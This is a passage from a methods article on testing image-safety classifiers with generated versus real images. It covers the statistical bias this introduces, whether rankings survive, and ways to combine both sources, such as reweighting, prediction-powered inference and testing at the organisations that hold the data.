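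Σ (*q* − *p*) · *d* + Σ *q* · (*d̂* − *d*),

which is the original formula with drops in place of errors. It is certain to be zero if the perturbation does equal damage to every kind of image from both sources. Otherwise the two terms would have to cancel by luck.

Suppose a perturbation makes the classifier in the worked example miss a further 10% of the plain photographs, 30% of the partly hidden ones and 20% of the unforeseen ones. On generated images, it misses a further 18% of the plain ones and 30% of the partly hidden ones. The true drop in recall is 13.2 points, but the test estimates 19.2. Before the perturbation, the test's estimate of recall was 2.2 points too high (89.8% against 87.6%). Afterwards, it is 3.8 points too low (70.6% against 74.4%). Because these errors have opposite signs, they add together when one score is subtracted from the other, so the estimated drop is 6.0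 points too large, a bigger error than in either score.

Even with the simplest rendering gap, a perturbation is unlikely to lower recall equally on photographs and generated images. In the earlier example, a classifier flags an image when an internal sum is above zero, and the sum averages 2 for unsafe photographs and 0.5 for unsafe generated images. If the sums are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a perturbation that lowers every sum by 1 raises the share of missed photographs from 2.3% to 15.9%, a drop in recall of 13.6 points. For generated images, the share rises from 30.9% to 69.1%, a drop of 38.3 points. The drop is larger for generated images because more of them have sums between 0 and 1, which the perturbation pushes below the threshold.

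In UnsafeBench's FGSM results, the drops differ between photographs and generated images. The direction of the difference can depend on the attack. Stable Diffusion's filter did much worse on the generated images under FGSM, but was about two points more robust on them under DeepFool. A tester who wants to rely on cancellation therefore has to show, for the classifier and perturbation in question, that the drop is similar on at least a sample of photographs.

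### When rankings survive

People who only need to choose between classifiers can tolerate a lot of bias if it affects them all about equally. If classifier A leads classifier B on photographs, it will also lead on generated images unless the generated set favours B by more than that lead. The ranking is therefore more likely to reverse when the lead is small.

*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each outcome with drone images. In one test, four systems looked for road debris in 76 real images and in 200 images that a generator made by editing real drone footage. All four had lower F1 scores on the generated images, by 0.08 to 0.21, but their order stayed the same. Gemini 3.5 Flash led the runner-up by 0.20 on the real images, and both scores fell by nearly the same amount on the generated ones. When the researchers resampled the images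 10,000 times, Gemini came first every time on both sets, but the order of the other three was too uncertain to confirm on either.

Their other test used four object detectors, 1,610 real images and 446 generated ones. This time all four detectors scored higher on the generated images, but the one that had come first on the real images came last. It had led the runner-up by only 1.3 points on the real images, and its score rose by 5.9 points on the generated ones while the runner-up's rose by 20.0. Three of the six pairwise comparisons reversed, all involving this detector. The generated images showed different scenes from the real ones, so coverage may explain more of the reversal than rendering does. Because the real scores were so close, chance may also explain some of the original order.

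Systems can fail differently on generated images than on real ones even when their ranking stays the same. In the debris test, the lowest-ranked system made about 2 false detections per real image and more than 10 per generated image, while the number of correct detections was nearly the same. Someone who used the generated images to decide what to fix would have concentrated on false detections, which were a much smaller problem on real images.

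Rankings are only meaningful if every classifier is tested on the same images. Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested each of their networks on new images from the generator that had supplied its training data. The two networks with the highest scores were the two worst on photographs. If two developers each test on their own generated benchmark, the one with the better score may just have the easier benchmark.

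### Why more generated images don't help

Generating more images reduces random error but not bias. With 500 generated images, the estimated recall of 89.8% in the worked example has a 95% confidence interval of about 87.1% to 92.5%, which includes the true value of 87.6%. With 10,000 images, the interval narrows to 89.2% to 90.4%, and the true value is well outside it. The interval reflects how much the estimate would vary with new images from the same generator and prompts, but not any difference between results on generated images and on photographs.

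Even this interval is too narrow if many images share a prompt, since images from the same prompt tend to be similarly easy or hard to classify. With ten images per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between their results, 10,000 images give an estimate about as precise as 1,800 independent ones would.

A random sample of about 225 unsafe photographs would have a standard error of 2.2 points, as large as the bias of the generated set. A larger random sample of photographs would, on average, give an estimate closer to the truth than any number of these generated images. But if one upload in a hundred is unsafe, somebody would have to look through about 22,500 random uploads to find 225 unsafe photographs.

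## How can generated and real images be combined in one test?

The simplest way to combine generated and real images is to pool them and calculate one score, but this works badly. In the worked example of the three kinds of unsafe photograph, the classifier's true recall was 87.6%, while the estimate from the generated set was 89.8%. Pooling 225 unsafe photographs with 2,000 generated images gives an expected estimate of 89.6%, so the photographs hardly change it. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) warns more generally that treating synthetic data as observed data can lead to biased and invalid conclusions.

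### A random sample of real images

To find out how biased a generated set is, a tester needs labelled images drawn at random from the target population, for instance from a month of uploads, rather than selected by keyword. The difference between the classifier's error rates on the two sets estimates the bias.

Subtracting this bias from the generated score only gives back the result from the real sample. If recall is 89.8% on the generated set and 86% on the photographs, the estimated bias is 3.8 points, and subtracting that from 89.8% gives 86% again. The generated images don't affect the corrected estimate, however many there are. They can improve the overall estimate only if the tester knows something more, such as which generated image corresponds to which photograph.

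The real sample also has to be fairly large. With 225 unsafe photographs, the margin of error on recall is about 4.3 points. Reducing it to 2.2 points, the size of the bias in the worked example, takes about 860 photographs.

Discovering a kind of image that the generated set lacks is cheaper. If a kind has share *p*, a random sample of *n* images contains none of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to be at most 0.05, so

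*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. For a kind that makes up 0.5% of the population, *n* is 598. The guarantee applies to each kind separately, so if there are twenty such kinds, a sample of 598 will miss one of them on average.

Measuring the classifier's error rate on this kind of image takes a random sample of about 20,000, which is 33 times as many images as it takes to find one example. A sample that size would contain about 100 images of the kind, enough for a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If the 0.5% is a share of unsafe images and only one upload in a hundred is unsafe, finding even one example takes about 60,000 uploads.

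Testers can reduce this work by reviewing a larger share of the uploads that are likely to be unsafe. Suppose 100,000 uploads contain 1,000 unsafe images, and a detector with a very low threshold flags 5,000 uploads that include 950 of them. Reviewers could look at all 5,000 flagged uploads and a random 5,000 of the other 95,000, counting each unsafe image in the second group 19 times. This takes a tenth of the work of reviewing every upload, but the second group would contain only two or three unsafe images, so the estimate is least reliable for the unsafe images that the detector misses.

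### Copies made from captions

A tester can pair each real photograph with a generated copy. A vision-language model describes the photograph, an image generator makes a new image from the description, and a person checks and labels the copy. The tester then runs the classifier on both images, which ideally differ only in how they were made.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this design in *MDMR-Bench*, a benchmark that isn't about safety. It tests image generators that combine several reference pictures into a new image, and 29% of its reference pictures are generated. To see whether that mattered, the researchers chose 100 cases with only real reference pictures, captioned each picture, and had Nano Banana Pro, a Google image generator, draw replacements from the captions. They ran two generators on both versions, and a vision-language model scored the results by answering yes-or-no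 questions.

| Generator tested | Reference pictures | Composition | Minimality | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | real | 80.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | generated | 85.5 | 80.0 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| Seedream 5.0 | real | 84.6 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 82.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 | generated | 87.5 | 75.8 | 88.8 | 83.2 |

"Composition" measures whether the parts fit together plausibly, and "minimality" measures whether the generator avoided changes that nobody requested. Changing the source of the pictures barely affected the overall scores, and Nano Banana Pro's lead stayed at about four points. But composition improved and minimality got worse for both generators, by up to 5.6 points. A tester who looked only at the overall score would miss these changes.

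Chance could explain the small overall changes. When Zheng and colleagues repeated a different set of 101 cases three times, Nano Banana Pro's overall score varied from 84.7 to 87.2. They don't report this variation for the separate measures, so some of the five-point shifts may also be noise. Three of those shifts go in the same direction for both generators, which is some evidence that they aren't noise.

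The same design can measure the coverage gap and the rendering gap separately for a safety classifier. Suppose a tester copies 300 unsafe photographs, of which the classifier misses 37 (12.3%). Sixty of the copies don't show the unsafe content. Among the 240 photographs with successful copies, the classifier misses 19 (7.9%), and among the copies themselves it misses 24 (10.0%). Dropping the 60 photographs without successful copies lowers the measured miss rate by 4.4 points (the coverage gap), and replacing the other 240 with their copies raises it by 2.1 points (the rendering gap). The tester should keep the failed copies in the records because they show which content the generator can't reproduce.

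However, captions lose a lot of detail. Zheng and colleagues point out that text often can't specify the exact look of clothing, a pose or an artistic style. A caption may mention a woman on a beach but omit the hand that covers her nipple, and the copy then loses that detail. Copies also tend to be tidier, and Zheng and colleagues generated some of their pictures partly to get "cleaner images". A classifier may do better on copies because they are less cluttered, and the tester would mistake this for an effect of rendering. Lightly editing the photograph would preserve more detail than redrawing it, but the result would still show the real person.

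The method suits a platform or research group that already lawfully holds real unsafe photographs and has permission to run a captioning model on them.

### Reweighting the generated images

A tester who knows how common each kind of image is in the target population can weight the generated images to match. Each image gets the weight *p*/*q*, where *p* is its kind's share of the target population and *q* is its kind's share of the generated set. The weighted error rate is Σ *p* · *ê*, summed over all kinds, where *ê* is the classifier's error rate on generated images of each kind. The weighted mix matches the population only if the generated set contains every kind, and the weighting does not remove the rendering gap.

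The share of each kind of image has to come from a random sample of real images, and it is imprecise if that sample is small. With 225 photographs, a share of 12% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The kinds also have to be narrow. If "partly hidden" covers both a sheer curtain and a dark corner, the test can still have the wrong mix of the two.

Large weights waste data too. Suppose 20 of 1,000 generated images show crowds, but crowds make up 20% of the real images. Each crowd image then gets a weight of 10 and every other image a weight of 0.82. A common measure of what remains is the effective sample size,

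*n*ₑ = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²,

which is only 377 here. van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, describe the same problem with real data, where the groups that need the most weight often have the fewest examples. With an image generator, it is better to make another few hundred crowd images than to give 20 of them a large weight.

Van Breugel and colleagues trained a generator on the real test data and used it to produce more examples of small groups. This gave more accurate estimates for those groups than the real data alone. But they worked with tables, such as census records, and their generator was trained on data from the target population, whereas a text-to-image model hasn't been trained on a platform's uploads. Training one on the unsafe uploads would mean storing them, and the model might reproduce the likenesses of some of the people in them.

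*Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on a classifier's true error from a few real examples and many generated ones. The bound requires generated examples to fall into each region of the data about as often as real ones do. The researchers don't know the real frequencies, so they use the generator's, arguing that a good generator closely approximates the real data. In image safety, this would mean assuming there is no gap between what generated and real images cover. They tested the method only on simulated and tabular data.

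### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine a few trusted labels with many model predictions and still get valid confidence intervals. The method works well for testing classifiers, but generated images can't replace the large set of unlabeled real images it needs to estimate performance on real images.

Let *Z* be 1 if the classifier is wrong about an image according to a person, and 0 otherwise. Let *g* be the same verdict according to an AI labeller. A person labels *n* images, and the AI labels those and another *N*. The estimated error rate is

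(mean of *g* over the *N* images) + (mean of *Z* − *g* over the *n* images).

AI labels are cheap but may be biased, so we compare them with human labels on a smaller sample to measure and correct the bias. Suppose the AI labeller finds the classifier wrong on 4.0% of 100,000 uploads. On another 1,000 uploads, it finds the classifier wrong on 42 (4.2%), while people find it wrong on 30 (3.0%). The AI labeller overestimates the error rate by 1.2 percentage points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 4.0 − 1.2, or 2.8%.

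The gain is a narrower interval. The variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(*Z* − *g*)/*n* + Var(*g*)/*N*.

If 27 of the errors found by people are among the 42 found by the AI, the margin of error is about 0.84 points, compared with 1.06 for the 1,000 human labels alone. Reaching 0.84 with human labels alone would take about 1,600 labels.

A refinement multiplies *g* by a constant λ in both parts. If λ is 0, the AI labels have no effect, and if it is 1, the method is the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. In the example, the best λ is about 0.63, which makes the estimate as precise as one from about 2,300 human labels.

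*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to five image-recognition networks on ImageNet, using each network's own confidence as the automatic prediction. This improved the estimates about as much as labelling 50% more images would have. The "synthetic data" in the paper's subtitle refers to labels that a model assigned to real images, not to generated images.

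That difference is crucial, because the method assumes that the *n* images and the *N* images come from the same population. If the tester replaces the 100,000 uploads with generated images, the estimate is wrong by

λ × (mean of *g* on generated images − mean of *g* on real images).

Suppose the AI labeller finds the classifier wrong on 9% of the generated images. With λ at one, the estimate is 9.0 − 1.2 = 7.8%, although the true rate is about 3%. The interval is still narrow, and the tester can't detect the mistake from the formula. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to certain forms of distribution shift, but the tester would have to show that the shift from photographs to generated images is one of them.

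Generated images can be combined with real ones in one test if each is made from a particular real image. Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) do this with text in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, giving a language model one real text at a time and asking for a similar one. Because every synthetic text is paired with a real one, the method can measure how well one predicts the other. If they are unrelated, the synthetic texts don't make the results worse in large samples.

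For images, this would mean generating a caption-matched copy of every upload in both groups and letting *g* be the classifier's error on the copy. The guarantee would hold, but the copies would seldom be worth making, because anyone who can caption 100,000 uploads can also have an AI label them directly, and those labels will probably predict the human verdict better than the copies do.

*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for testers who have some real images. It uses synthetic data when they are good, falls back on the real data when they are poor, and keeps the error rate below a chosen limit in either case. Adding a poor set of generated images therefore has no benefit, but it leaves the tester no worse off than using the real images alone.

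### Learning the gap from earlier classifiers

Sometimes a tester has no real images for the classifier being tested. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, point out that synthetic data then can't support any conclusion about real data without an assumption about how the two are related. They propose learning this relationship from earlier tasks that had both kinds of data. The tester records the gap between the real and synthetic results on each earlier task, then uses those gaps to decide how much to widen the interval for the new task.

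The seven classifiers that Qu and colleagues ran on UnsafeBench's sexual images can serve as such a history. LLaVA had the largest gap between its F1 scores on real and generated images, at 0.192. If an eighth classifier is *exchangeable* with the seven, meaning that each of the eight is equally likely to have the largest gap, the chance that its gap exceeds 0.192 is at most one in eight. If its F1 on the generated images were 0.80, the tester could say with about 88% confidence that its F1 on the real ones is between 0.61 and 0.99, a wide range that sampling error would widen further.

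Tan and Zrnic's main example used a language model to imitate answers to an American election survey, and it had 33 earlier tasks. Intervals that treated the imitated answers as real were too narrow and often missed the true averages. The widened intervals contained the true averages at the intended rate.

The weak point is the assumption that classifiers are exchangeable. A vision-language model from 2026 may not behave like seven classifiers from 2024, and a classifier trained on images from the test's own generator needs separate treatment. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) found that testing such a model on data from the same generator overestimates its real performance, because the generator's quirks appear in both the training and the test data. Test data from a separately trained generator reduced this bias.

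### From real errors to new tests and back

It makes sense to alternate between the two sources, using photographs to find errors and generated images to explain them. Suppose reviewers look at a random sample of wrongly flagged photographs and see many women eating, as Leu and colleagues did. The classifier might be reacting to the face, the hands or the food. A tester can generate pairs of images that differ in only one of these, find the likely cause, and have the developer retrain the classifier. The tester can then use a new random sample of photographs to check whether the error rate on real images has fallen.

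Each round needs new labelled photographs, because the photographs that suggested the cause can't also confirm it, and developers who keep adjusting a classifier to do well on one test set will overfit to it. The tester can find the new photographs with a targeted search, because the aim is to measure the error rate within one kind of image, not how common that kind is.

The overall score also has to exclude the targeted images. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of 1,000 ordinary safe images and 20% of 300 generated pictures of women eating, the combined false alarm rate is 6.2%, which doesn't describe any real population of images.

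### Can a quality metric validate a test set?

Many researchers judge generated images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network called Inception turns every image into a feature vector, and the metric compares the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the real vectors (r) with those of the generated ones (g):

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½).

A lower FID is better, but even a low FID can't show that a test set is complete. If the set lacks a kind of image that makes up 0.5% of real images, the feature mean shifts by only 0.5% of the distance between that kind and the rest, and the formula squares this small shift. FID also doesn't check whether the labels are correct.

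In *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026) tested how well 16 metrics select generated images for training a classifier, not for testing one. They generated 275,472 images of seven types of skin lesion, using 16 combinations of settings. They used each metric in turn to select 8,012 images, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on 2,003 real photographs. The table compares FID's selection with a random one by F2 score, which is like F1 but gives recall more weight.

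| Lesion type | FID's selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Vascular lesion | 0.680 | 0.548 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.583 | 0.528 |
| Melanoma | 0.373 | 0.326 |
| Actinic keratosis | 0.375 | 0.343 |
| Benign keratosis | 0.502 | 0.492 |
| Mole | 0.927 | 0.930 |
| Dermatofibroma | 0.137 | 0.156 |

FID helped on average (0.511 against 0.475), and clearly for vascular lesions, but gave no measurable advantage for dermatofibroma, the rarest type. Of the 12 metrics that score images individually, 11 did worse than random selection. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little. The settings with the best FID also produced the images closest to the training photographs, and FID can't distinguish realistic images from memorised ones.

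A classifier can learn well from images that leave out the rarest cases, but a test without those cases can't measure its errors on them. The study is therefore indirect evidence about test sets. Its main lesson is that a single average can hide large differences between kinds of image. Calculating FID separately for each kind would show these differences, but it takes roughly 2,048 real images and as many generated ones. Kumarasinghe and colleagues couldn't do this because six of their seven lesion types had fewer than 900 real photographs. Rare kinds of unsafe image would have the same problem.

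A poor FID suggests that a generated set looks unlike the photographs. The direct way to validate the set is to run several classifiers on it and on a sample of real images, and compare their error rates for each kind of image.

### Testing where the real images are kept

A developer can test a classifier on real images without receiving them by sending the classifier to an organisation that already holds the images lawfully, which runs it and returns the results. The data trust that Cintaqia and colleagues propose could do this with images from consenting adults. For child sexual abuse material, testing at an authorised organisation is the only one of these methods available, because generated copies would be illegal too.

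For this arrangement, the holder needs staff, computers and assurance that the software is safe to run. The developer can't see the misclassified images, so they would learn little from totals alone about what to fix. The holder can return counts for each kind of image, with a short written description of typical errors where this is lawful and doesn't identify anyone. For legal content, the developer can then generate new images from the descriptions and study the errors without the originals. Limiting how often developers may submit a classifier keeps them from tuning it to the hidden images.

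The result also applies only to images like those the holder has. Images that users noticed and reported, for example, may differ a lot from a random sample of uploads.

### What to report

Readers can judge a combined test only if its authors describe both sources in enough detail:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Target population | Which images the classifier will screen, and roughly what share of them is unsafe |
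| Real images | Where they came from, and whether the sample was random |
| Generator | Model, version, guidance setting and filters, the source of the prompts, and the number of images per prompt |
| Labelling | The written policy, whether the labellers saw the image or only the prompt, and how often they disagreed |
| Discarded images | How many from each source, at which step, and why |
| Classifier | Version, threshold and any instructions |
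| Results | Recall and false positive rate for each source and each kind of image, with the counts |

The counts matter most for rare kinds of image. If a classifier misses 3 of 12 real photographs of one kind, the measured miss rate is 25%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%.
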